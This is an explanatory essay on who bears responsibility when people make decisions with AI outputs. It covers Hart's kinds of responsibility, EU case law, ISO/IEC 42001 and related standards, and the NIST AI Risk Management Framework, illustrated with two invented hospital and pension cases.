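# Who is responsible for human decisions made with AI: management standards, risk frameworks and professional duties

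## AI-assisted decisions and the kinds of responsibility

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person formally makes after seeing the output of an AI system, such as a score, a diagnosis or a recommendation. For example, a bank employee may refuse a loan after reading a credit score, or a judge may sentence a defendant after seeing a computed estimate of the risk of reoffending. Because the person relied partly on the system's output, the company that built the system, the organisation that bought it and the person who made the decision can each blame the others if the decision harms somebody.

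Some organisations seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or adopt the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Doctors, pension trustees and public officials also have older obligations that apply whatever software they use. Working out how all of these divide responsibility requires care, because "responsible" has several meanings and people arguing about AI easily switch between them.

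### From developer to affected person

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines two of the parties to an AI-assisted decision, the provider and the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Deployers are usually organisations, such as hospitals or banks, though a doctor in solo practice would also qualify. Inside the deploying organisation, a decision-maker accepts, changes or rejects the system's output. The affected person, such as a patient, borrower or pension-fund member, rarely has any say in choosing the system and may not know that it exists.

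In practice, other companies also supply data and components, managers set workloads, and regulators approve products. Philosophers use the term "many hands" for the problem that arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can easily tell who was responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the manufacturer's testing was inadequate, and the interface was bad. People exaggerated the machine's reliability, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, since each failing might have been harmless without the rest.

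Machine learning makes responsibility harder to trace. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that developers train such systems without writing a complete set of instructions, so even they are less sure what the system will do than they would be with ordinary software.

An AI output and the decision a person bases on it are separate events, but ordinary language blurs them. The AI Act's definition of an AI system lists "decisions" among the outputs, along with predictions, content and recommendations. Porter and colleagues mark the difference by writing "decision\*" for a machine's output and keeping "decision" for what a human or an institution makes. The distinction matters because an AI system is not a legal person and, on the dominant philosophical view, not a moral agent either. An inquiry that traces a harm back to a decision\* therefore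 has to continue until it reaches people or institutions.

In practice, the human step in an AI-assisted decision sometimes adds very little. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, adding that its clients made the actual decisions. The legal question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which in principle forbids basing decisions that significantly affect a person solely on automated processing.

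The Court held that the score itself counts as such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. The judges also worried that, if only the bank's act counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it lacked the information. The ruling is about data protection and leaves open who would pay for a wrongful refusal, but it means that a score can count as a decision even when a lender signs off on the outcome.

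### What "responsible" can mean

Most modern accounts of responsibility start from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1968 separated the senses of the word with a story about a drunken sea captain, reproduced in Deborah G. Johnson's *Responsibility*. The captain is responsible for everyone aboard, but he drinks throughout the voyage and is responsible for the wreck. Doctors judge him sane and so responsible for his actions. He blames the winter storms, but the courts hold him responsible for criminal negligence and for the losses, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. Hart sorted these uses into role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Capacity responsibility is the mental ability to understand and control one's conduct, which discussions of professional decisions normally take for granted.

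**Role responsibility** consists of the duties that come with a position. Hart used "position" loosely. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility. But he doubted that every duty counts. A soldier whose officer orders him to pick up one piece of litter has a duty, but it would be odd to call the litter his responsibility. As Karin Boxer explains in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, Hart's best guess was that responsibilities are the larger duties, which require care and attention over a long period. They exist whether or not anything goes wrong.

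An organisation can also assign such duties badly. Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable responsibility is a driver's duty to take over instantly from an automated vehicle.

**Causal responsibility** is just causation, so storms can have it as well as people. Boxer cites Hart's observation that to say a living person *was* responsible for a wreck is to say that the person caused it, while to say that the person *is* responsible is to assign liability or blame. Porter and colleagues use a test of causation from legal theory called NESS, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. A dropped match, dry straw and air together suffice for a barn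 fire, and each is a cause because the set would not suffice without it. The test therefore identifies many causes for one event and does not rank them, which is one reason to keep causation apart from blame. People find it hard to separate the two, and NHS England has advised those who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame.

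**Liability** is the legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. In common-law countries, the usual route to compensation is a negligence claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of a reasonable person carrying out the same function. Criminal liability generally also requires a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness.

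Liability does not always require fault. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit. Porter and colleagues hold that causal responsibility is a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a related analysis of safety-critical AI, states that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The two positions are compatible if the condition requires only that someone caused the harm, even if a different party is liable for it.

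According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts of **moral blameworthiness** require a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect from one another. Johnson gives the example of a driver who has a heart attack, runs a stop sign as a result, and causes a crash but is not to blame for it.

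When people make decisions with AI, the knowledge condition is often the hardest to meet. A 2016 investigation of risk scores in American courts found that judges did not fully understand how the software calculated its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for blame.

**Accountability** is often used as a synonym for all of the above, but the narrower definition in Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is more useful. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional association. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from simply providing information.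 Publishing a report about an AI system is therefore only transparency, unless a particular body can question the people who wrote it and act on their answers.

Accountability in Bovens's sense does not depend on guilt. A doctor who explains a death to a disciplinary panel has been accountable even if the panel finds no fault. Not all legal texts use the word this way. In the GDPR, "accountability" is the duty of whoever controls personal data to be able to demonstrate compliance. In both senses, the obligation falls on people and institutions. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, attributes to a 1979 IBM training manual the line "A computer can never be held accountable" and the conclusion that computers should therefore make no management decisions.

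Hart's captain held every kind of responsibility at once. The distinctions matter more when an AI system is involved, because the different kinds may not all fall on one person. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an invented collision at sea. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo vessel by remote control and sees that it will hit another ship. Before the operator can act, the connection drops and the vessel switches to autonomous operation. It is raining hard, and salt has built up on camera lenses that nobody has maintained properly. The vessel's neural network cannot classify the obstacle in time, so the vessel holds its course and hits the other ship, killing several of its crew.

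The causes of the collision included the lost connection, the dirty cameras, the network's failure and the manufacturer's earlier decision that the system was safe to install. The remote operator had a role responsibility to steer clear but could not send the signal, and so bears no moral blame for its absence, though they might be blamed for failing to raise an alarm by other means. The vessel's owner is a better candidate for blame, because they could probably have foreseen that neglected cameras made a collision more likely. In the example, the manufacturer is liable because a lawyer wins a product claim against it, but a claimant might choose to sue over the cameras because that case is easier to prove than one about the AI. An official inquiry with power to impose consequences could hold all of these parties accountable by demanding explanations before anyone had settled who was at fault.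 The collision-avoidance system was a cause and had a task, but no other kind of responsibility applies to it.

### Standards, guidance, law and professional duty

The rules that assign these responsibilities differ in force. A certifiable standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 binds an organisation only because the organisation chose it. An outside body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, and an organisation that stops meeting the standard could lose the certificate and perhaps some customers. Contracts and legislation can give a standard more force. If a hospital writes the standard into a purchase contract, a supplier who ignores it is in breach, although generally only the hospital can sue on the contract and a patient cannot. The AI Act provides for "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and which providers can follow to show that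 they comply with the Act.

Voluntary guidance, such as the NIST framework, does not even offer a certificate, and an organisation can adopt as much of it as it likes. Official authorship does not make guidance binding. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to read the AI Act's definition, but state that they are "not binding" and that authoritative interpretation belongs ultimately to the Court of Justice. Guidance can still matter after an accident, because a court deciding what a reasonable organisation would have done may consider the published advice.

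Binding law applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it. In OQ's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the affected person never invokes it. OQ could complain to a public authority and, when the authority rejected her complaint, take the authority to court.

Professional duty attaches to the individual, so a doctor carries it from one employer to the next. A professional body enforces its code of conduct through discipline, up to removing the right to practise. Separately, the courts enforce a standard of care, which is the skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession. A pension trustee need not belong to a profession, but the office makes the trustee a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act with loyalty and care in other people's interest.

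These obligations can therefore lead to different parties being held responsible for the same event. For example, an organisation may keep its certificate after an incident for which a professional body disciplines one of its staff. Important work can also go undone even when all these obligations formally exist. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for clinical AI when law applies but nobody has clearly allocated, or consistently carries out, the work of validating, monitoring and correcting the system.

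### Two constructed cases

Both of the following cases are invented.

*The missed bleed.* A company develops a tool that checks emergency head scans and sells it to a hospital. A patient arrives after a fall, and the tool marks the scan as normal. A radiologist on the hospital's staff sees the mark, looks through the images and signs a report of no bleeding. The emergency department sends the patient home. The scan did show a small bleed, which grows overnight and leaves the patient with lasting brain damage.

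*The pension loss.* A pension fund licenses an AI investment-advice system from a software company. The system recommends selling part of the fund's government bonds and buying corporate debt, and gives a short explanation. A trustee authorized to act for the board reads the recommendation and approves the change. Over the next year, several of the corporate borrowers default, and the fund loses money it would have kept with its old portfolio. The fund's members, who depend on it for their retirement income, had no part in the decision.

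## The management system: what ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The hospital in the missed-bleed case might hold a certificate for how it manages AI. The main standard for such certificates is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives for its AI. Organisations that use or build AI can apply the standard, so the hospital and the company that sold it the scan-checking tool could each seek a certificate. National standards bodies have adopted the text unchanged, including the Bureau of Indian Standards, which published it as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

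Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard governs an organisation's processes, not specific AI systems. Context, contracts or the law have to define which risks are unacceptable. A hospital could therefore meet every requirement while using a mediocre tool, if it had assessed the risks properly and its managers had accepted them.

### From planning to correction

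ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as ISO's older standards for quality and information security. An organisation plans how to handle its risks, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. It then uses those corrections in its next plan. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. In ISO's drafting conventions, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Most of the passages about human decisions use "should" or "can".

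**Role and scope (clause 4).** The organisation works out its role in relation to each AI system and sets the boundary of the management system. The role names differ from those in the EU AI Act. The standard lists "AI deployers" among the producers of AI and "AI users" among the customers, so a hospital that is a deployer under the Act would probably be a customer under the standard. The boundary has larger consequences, because an "organization" can be one part of a bigger body, and "top management" then means whoever runs that part. A hospital could apparently certify its billing department and leave out radiology, as long as it documents the scope.

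**Leadership (clause 5).** Top management adopts an AI policy, provides resources and assigns roles.

**Planning (clause 6).** The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies its AI risks, assesses their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates their likelihood where it can, and ranks the risks against its criteria. ISO/IEC 23894 gives fuller guidance. For each risk that needs treatment, the organisation selects controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. The standard sets no figure for acceptable risk, so the hospital's managers might have to decide how many small bleeds the tool may miss if a radiologist also reads every scan.

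Clause 6 also requires a process for assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies, covering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to carry out the assessment. The clause sets no threshold for when an assessment is needed, although Dhiman describes it as necessary where a system has high potential impact. The guidance does let organisations define the circumstances that call for an assessment.

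**Clause 7 (support)** requires people whose work affects the organisation's "AI performance" to be competent, and the organisation to keep evidence that they are. The standard defines performance to include the results people achieve by using AI systems. On that reading, the clause covers the radiologist, and the hospital should be able to produce a training record or equivalent. Staff must also be aware of the AI policy, how they contribute to the management system, and the consequences of not conforming. The clause does not specifically require them to know when the tool tends to be wrong.

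**Operation and evaluation (clauses 8 and 9).** The organisation applies its controls, keeps control of relevant products from outside suppliers, and repeats its assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. The organisation itself decides what to measure, so a hospital could track how often the tool misses a bleed without tracking how often its radiologists miss the same bleed because they relied on the tool. Internal auditors then check the system, and top management reviews their results.

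**Improvement (clause 10).** When the organisation finds a nonconformity, it must deal with the consequences, determine the causes, look for similar cases and check that its remedy worked. A nonconformity is the "non-fulfilment of a requirement", so a wrong diagnosis does not automatically count as one, but it would if, for example, the radiologist had never received the training that the hospital's own rules prescribe. Requirements also include customary and implied expectations, so a strict auditor might argue that a long run of missed bleeds qualifies.

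### Choosing the controls

Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls under nine headings, covering subjects such as data quality, impact assessment and suppliers. The organisation compares the controls it has chosen with this list to check that it has not overlooked anything. It then writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and excluded.

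The opening paragraph of Annex A allows organisations to leave out controls or design their own, although the annex is labelled "normative", which normally means binding. They may leave out a control, for example, if their risk assessment found it unnecessary. Annex B, also labelled normative, gives guidance on each control, but organisations need not document or justify whether they follow it. Two certified hospitals may therefore run rather different systems, and anyone who wants to know what a certificate covers also needs the statement of applicability. The organisation must make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so patients have no clear right to see them.

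### Responsibility in the text

Clause 5.3 requires top management to ensure that responsibilities and authorities for "relevant roles" are assigned and communicated. It names only two duties that management must assign: ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard, and reporting to top management on the system's performance. A hospital could assign both to a compliance officer who has no contact with patients.

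Other clauses also assign responsibility. Under clause 6.1.3, managers accept the remaining risk, and under clause 6.2, the organisation must determine "who will be responsible" for achieving each of its AI objectives. These are role responsibilities in Hart's sense, and all of them concern management. The hospital decides whether a radiologist who reads scans with AI has a "relevant role".

According to the standard's introduction, an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability regarding its role". This evidence covers the organisation's role, not the quality of any single decision made with AI. It can also count against the organisation. A hospital that trained its radiologists will have records to prove it, but if it predicted in its risk assessment that the tool would miss small bleeds and nobody acted, its records will show that too. In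 Bovens's terms, the records alone amount only to transparency.

An entry in Annex C, which lists objectives that organisations might adopt, states that people previously answered for their own actions, and that these actions "can now be supported by or based on" an AI system. The entry gives no rule for how an error by the system affects the person's accountability.

### The controls nearest to the human decision

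Control A.3.2 calls for the organisation to define and allocate AI roles according to its needs. The accompanying guidance lists twelve areas that can require a defined role, including human oversight, security, privacy and supplier relationships. It also recommends defining each responsibility in enough detail for the person to carry it out. A hospital that took this seriously would write down what a radiologist should do when the tool and the images seem to disagree. But an auditor might also accept a table that only lists the radiology department as responsible for human oversight.

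Under the three controls on AI use in A.9, the organisation documents its processes for responsible use, documents its objectives for responsible use, and ensures that people use each system as its supplier intended. The third is the easiest to test. If the supplier's instructions state that a radiologist must read every scan, a department that reads only the scans the tool has flagged is in breach. In the missed-bleed case, however, the radiologist did look through the images, so the use matched the instructions on paper, whether or not the "normal" mark had already convinced the radiologist.

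The phrase "human oversight" appears in ISO/IEC 42001's Annex B guidance, most fully in the passage on responsible use. It does not appear in clauses 4 to 10 or in any of the 38 Annex A controls, although Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025), a guide to the Australian edition, lists human oversight among those controls. Under the guidance on responsible use, the organisation "should determine" at which stages to build in "meaningful human oversight", which "can include" human reviewers who check the system's outputs and have authority to override them. These reviewers should be trained in the system's instructions and their own duties. The guidance also suggests considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all.

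This advice is sensible, but it concerns the reviewer's authority and training. It does not address how much time a reviewer needs, how many outputs one person can check in a shift, or how an organisation would notice that its reviewers had begun to approve everything. The guidance on testing comes a little closer to these questions, since it suggests evaluating whether the people who make decisions from the outputs, or who are subject to those decisions, can interpret the outputs adequately. However, a radiologist could pass such a test and still defer to the tool too readily.

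The A.10 controls cover relationships with other organisations. Under A.10.2, an organisation ensures that responsibilities across the life of the AI system are divided among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. Under A.10.3, it ensures that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. According to the guidance, it should also require a supplier to correct a system that does not perform as intended. The hospital could use these controls to get the developer to disclose error rates and promise to report newly discovered faults. They do not address how responsibility is divided between the hospital and its own radiologist.

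Suppliers can also use the guidance to pass risks to their customers. The guidance gives the example of a provider that identifies a risk in how customers use its product and treats it by informing the customer, "so that the customer can then treat the corresponding risks". In the missed-bleed case, the developer might warn the hospital that the tool detects small bleeds poorly, and the hospital might treat the risk by forwarding the warning to its radiologists. Both organisations could then record the risk as treated, even though the patient's only real protection would be a busy radiologist reading the scan.

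### The governing body

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), consists mainly of guidance for an organisation's governing body, such as a board of directors. Its central position is that the governing body remains accountable for everything the organisation does and that this accountability "cannot be delegated". This accountability covers decisions made throughout the organisation, "including those that are made through the use of AI".

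Under this guidance, managers should choose the specific tools, following the board's direction. Board members should learn what AI can do and what risks it brings, and they should take responsibility for its use instead of assigning that responsibility to the system. For this reason, the guidance warns against anthropomorphising AI. It also lists failures members might have to answer for, including inadequate care, training and oversight, and mentions penalties, removal from office and legal redress as possible consequences.

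On this view, the hospital's board is accountable for the missed bleed even if none of its members had heard of the tool. That does not clear the radiologist, since both can owe explanations for the same event. The guidance does not settle who would pay the patient, but it makes it harder for a board to treat the report as solely the radiologist's responsibility, particularly if the board had approved staffing that left little time to read each scan.

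ISO/IEC 42001 borrows a definition of a governing body as the people "accountable for the performance and conformance of the organization", but its requirements place duties on the organisation and on top management, and none specifically on the board. An organisation can therefore be certified against 42001 without following ISO/IEC 38507, though notes in 42001 refer to it. The definition of a governing body lists trustees as an example. In the pension case, the person who approved the AI's recommendation belongs to the governing body, so most of the layers that separate a hospital board from a radiologist are absent.

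### What a certificate attests

According to Dhiman, accredited bodies issue certificates that typically last three years, with an audit each year to confirm that the organisation still conforms. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets the rules for certifiers. A certification body may not advise its clients on AI management, carry out their internal audits or outsource its certification work. It must also have insurance or similar cover for damage caused by its own failings in certification. This cover is separate from liability for a defective AI product.

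The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the organisation to label its products, processes or services. The developer of the scan-checking tool could advertise its certified management system, but it could not put a mark on the tool suggesting that an auditor had approved the tool. That would require a separate product certification scheme.

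A certificate is therefore evidence that the organisation had a working management system, within the stated scope, when the auditors visited. ISO's help site presents the standard as a way of "ensuring ethical deployment", which claims more than the clauses support. They require an organisation to set objectives and work towards them, and fairness is an objective it may choose. BSI, the British standards body, sells certification but is more cautious, telling prospective clients that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

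On 13 March 2026, CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) as a European standard without modification. Standards bodies in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, had until September 2026 to give it national status and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not oblige companies to use the standard or, by itself, make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

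There is little evidence about what certification achieves. Neither Dhiman nor BSI gives the number of certified organisations or data on whether they have fewer incidents than others. When BSI presented the British edition of the rules for certifiers, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), it called certifying AI management systems "a new certification market". The rules suggest that experienced auditors are scarce. The leader of an audit team should have taken part in at least three audits against 42001, but three information-security audits are enough during a transition period of up to two years after 2025.

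Certification might matter more if it affected liability. Dhiman reports that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both 42001 and the NIST framework as a basis for an affirmative defence, a ground on which a defendant can defeat a claim. Colorado repealed and replaced that act in 2026.

### The missed bleed as an auditor would see it

Suppose that the hospital's certificate covers radiology and that auditors arrive for the annual check a few months after the missed bleed. Standards Australia lists the core documents that an organisation should expect to maintain, and the clauses and controls add others. The auditors' request might look like this:

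| Document | Basis in ISO/IEC 42001 | What it could reveal about the case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the management system | Clause 4.3 | Whether emergency head scans fall inside the certificate |
| AI policy and role descriptions | Clauses 5.2 and 5.3, control A.3.2 | Who oversees the tool, and whether radiologists have a defined role |
| Risk assessment, treatment plan and acceptance of remaining risk | Clauses 6.1, 8.2 and 8.3 | Whether anyone foresaw a false "normal" mark, and which managers accepted the risk |
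| Statement of applicability | Clause 6.1.3 | Which controls the hospital adopted or left out |
| Impact assessment | Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 | Whether the hospital considered patients whom it might wrongly send home |
| Competence records | Clause 7.2 | Whether the radiologist had suitable training on the tool |
| Supplier's instructions and division of responsibilities | Controls A.9.4, A.10.2 and A.10.3 | What the developer disclosed about small bleeds, and who had to act on it |
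| Monitoring results and event logs | Clause 9.1, controls A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8 | How the tool performs in use, and perhaps what it marked on this scan |
| Internal audit reports and management reviews | Clauses 9.2 and 9.3 | Whether the hospital already knew of a weakness |
| Records of nonconformities and corrective action | Clause 10.2 | What the hospital did after the injury |

The list does not include the scan or the radiologist's report. The auditors can ask about an individual case, but the standard gives them no reason to re-read the images, and they would probably lack the skill. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an auditor to have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, with at least one year on AI systems. Every member of the team must have a general understanding of the terminology and risks of the client's sector. The certification body must also define what expertise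 each client requires, so it might bring in a medical specialist, but no rule requires a radiologist.

The hospital could also ask to keep patient records out of the audit because they are confidential. The certification body would then have to judge whether it could audit the management system adequately without them. It probably could, since most of the documents on the list don't name any patients.

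The event logs may help less than expected. The guidance suggests recording when the system ran, the data it processed and any outputs outside its intended range of operation. Such a log could show that the tool marked the scan as normal, but it need not show whether the radiologist saw the mark before or after looking at the images, or how long the reading took. Those facts would matter a great deal in judging whether the radiologist had relied too heavily on the tool.

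If the auditors do learn of the injury, they should trace it back to the hospital's management system. ISO/IEC requires that the team be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people to the relevant elements of that system, so the auditors would look for problems such as missing training or poor monitoring. Suppose the hospital's own review had concluded that the radiologist was careless and needed retraining. The auditors would check that the hospital had determined the causes, looked for similar misses and tested whether the retraining worked. A good auditor might challenge a thin analysis, but has no mandate to decide whether the radiologist met the standard of care.

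The audit result therefore may not reflect how well the radiologist read the scan. A hospital with complete records could keep its certificate after the missed bleed. Another hospital, whose radiologist caught the same bleed despite the tool's mark, could receive a finding of nonconformity because nobody had documented the radiologist's training.

A hospital can adopt stricter controls of its own so that the audit covers more of how its staff make decisions with AI. It might require radiologists to record a first impression before the tool's mark appears on the screen, and include that rule in its statement of applicability. Auditors could then check the timestamps on a sample of reports to see whether the department follows the rule, though this would not show whether the first impressions were right.

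## The risk framework: how NIST assigns roles

If the pension fund in the second constructed case does not want an annual audit of how it manages AI, it could instead use the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023 after Congress called for one in a 2020 law. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for organisations of any size in any sector. It is meant for "AI actors", a term NIST took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The term covers both organisations and individuals who deploy or operate AI, so a trustee who acts on an AI system's recommendations probably counts as one, though most of the text is about what organisations do.

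### Outcomes instead of requirements

The core of the framework is a list of 72 outcomes in 19 categories, grouped under four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and working culture that the other functions depend on. Map covers finding out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, and leads to a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing the system and tracking its risks. Under Manage, the organisation ranks the risks, responds by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them, and prepares for incidents.

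For the scan-checking tool, the hospital would identify missed bleeds as a risk under Map, count them under Measure, and decide under Manage whether it can tolerate that number. Under Govern, it would already have settled who makes that decision.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) words each outcome as something the organisation has already achieved, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", and leaves the organisation to decide how to achieve it. A companion Playbook suggests actions, but it is also voluntary, and NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". Organisations may choose which categories to apply and, unlike with ISO/IEC 42001, no auditor certifies the result. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say that they use the framework while having few practices in common, so a customer learns little from that claim unless the company shows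 which outcomes it has reached.

ISO also publishes risk guidance. ISO 31000 covers risks of every kind, and organisations cannot be certified against it, as with the NIST framework. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI, and a timeline in Schlenoff's keynote for an American National Standards Institute summit dates it to February 2023, a month after the NIST framework. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Its process runs from setting the context through identifying, analysing and evaluating risks to treating them, which overlaps heavily with NIST's Map, Measure and Manage. The main difference is that an organisation using the ISO documents starts from its own objectives, so harm to a patient enters the analysis because avoiding it is one of those objectives, while NIST names risks to individuals and society directly. The two are compatible, and a hospital could use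 ISO/IEC 23894 for its risk assessments and the NIST outcomes to check what it has missed.

### The outcomes about people

Five of the 72 outcomes bear most directly on who does what when people work with AI.

Under Govern 2.1, the organisation documents roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for "mapping, measuring, and managing AI risks" and makes them clear to individuals and teams. In one respect this is harder to satisfy than the corresponding clause of ISO/IEC 42001, because staff have to understand their roles and a memo may not be enough. But these are risk management roles, and a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool may not have one. In a hospital that has achieved this outcome, the radiologist should still at least know whom to call when the tool behaves oddly.

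Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI. That would include buying the tool despite its record on small bleeds, but not signing a report on one patient. The phrase could mean that executives make these decisions themselves or that they answer for them afterwards, and NIST does not specify which. Either way, this is a role responsibility in Hart's sense, and a voluntary document cannot make an executive liable.

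Govern 3.2 most directly addresses the person making the decision. It calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for oversight and for "human-AI configurations", the ways people and AI systems share a task. For example, the radiologist might see the tool's mark before looking at the images, or might read the images first and then use the tool as a check. These configurations could produce different errors even with the same people and software. Differentiating roles is useful because using an output and overseeing a system are different jobs. A colleague with the monitoring data can see that the tool has missed more bleeds this month than last, which a radiologist cannot tell from reading one scan.

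Under Map 3.4, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its process for ensuring "operator and practitioner proficiency with AI system performance and trustworthiness". ISO/IEC 42001 requires competence in more general terms. A radiologist could be excellent at reading scans and well trained in the tool's menus, yet not know that the tool performs poorly on small bleeds. On a natural reading, Map 3.4 covers that missing knowledge.

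Under Map 3.5, the organisation likewise defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. How useful this is depends on what counts as assessment. A manager might read the oversight policy and find it satisfactory, or might insert scans with known bleeds into the normal workload and count how many the radiologists catch when the tool has marked them as normal. Map 3.5 allows either. Measure 1.2 somewhat supports the stricter approach, because it calls for regular assessment of the "effectiveness of existing controls". A hospital that lists its radiologists' review as a control against the tool's errors should therefore check whether the review works. NIST's introduction to the Measure function also mentions tracking metrics for human-AI configurations, but none of the 22 outcomes under that function specifies one.

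The framework is less specific about who answers for a bad result. The *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), as copied in the policy archive AGORA, makes it "the joint responsibility of all AI actors" to determine whether AI suits a purpose and how to use it responsibly. This is a reasonable appeal to everyone involved, but it does nothing to solve the problem of many hands, since each party can point to the others' share. NIST notes that expectations of accountability differ between cultures, sectors and legal systems. It advises considering each AI actor's role in accountability for outcomes, but gives no method for dividing that accountability among the actors.

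### What NIST treats as unsettled

NIST recognises that the person reading an AI system's output can be a source of error. It lists three kinds of AI bias: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive. Human-cognitive biases affect how people use the system's output to make a decision or fill in missing information, and NIST calls them "omnipresent" in decisions across a system's life.

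Appendix C of the framework covers human-AI interaction, much of which it presents as needing further research. The configurations it describes range from fully autonomous to fully manual. A system may decide by itself, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. Some systems, such as those that compress video, may need no human oversight. In some tasks that depend on perception, the AI can amplify human biases, so that the pair makes more biased decisions than either would alone. In other arrangements, the two compensate for each other's weaknesses. People also interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their skills and preferences.

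These open questions limit what the five outcomes can achieve. An organisation can define an oversight process in good faith and still choose a configuration that makes decisions worse, and in 2023 NIST had no general rule for choosing between configurations. Reading scans is partly a perceptual task, so the hospital has particular reason to test its configuration before relying on it.

The Generative AI Profile, released on 26 July 2024 according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists human-AI configuration as a separate risk. People may treat a system as if it were human, become emotionally entangled with it or rely on it too much. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite, algorithmic aversion,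 is an unwarranted reluctance to use the output, so more scepticism is not always better.

The profile suggests setting acceptable-use policies for different human-AI configurations, including those for decision-making tasks, and monitoring their outcomes over time. It also suggests testing human proficiency separately from the system's capabilities. For example, a vendor's benchmark may show that an investment system analyses bonds well without showing whether a trustee can recognise a bad analysis. The profile sets no minimum score for either test.

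### A revision in progress

NIST is revising the framework for reasons that have little to do with human oversight. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026, slides from NIST (2026) listed the revision among the institute's tasks under the plan. NIST's pages describe the revision as in progress, but it had apparently not published a draft by early December 2026, so organisations are still working from the 2023 text.

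The revision could unintentionally affect the outcomes about people. Govern 3.2 is in a category headed "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", although the outcome itself does not concern diversity. NIST could change the heading and keep the outcome's wording, but deleting the whole category would remove the framework's most direct statement about roles in human-AI configurations.

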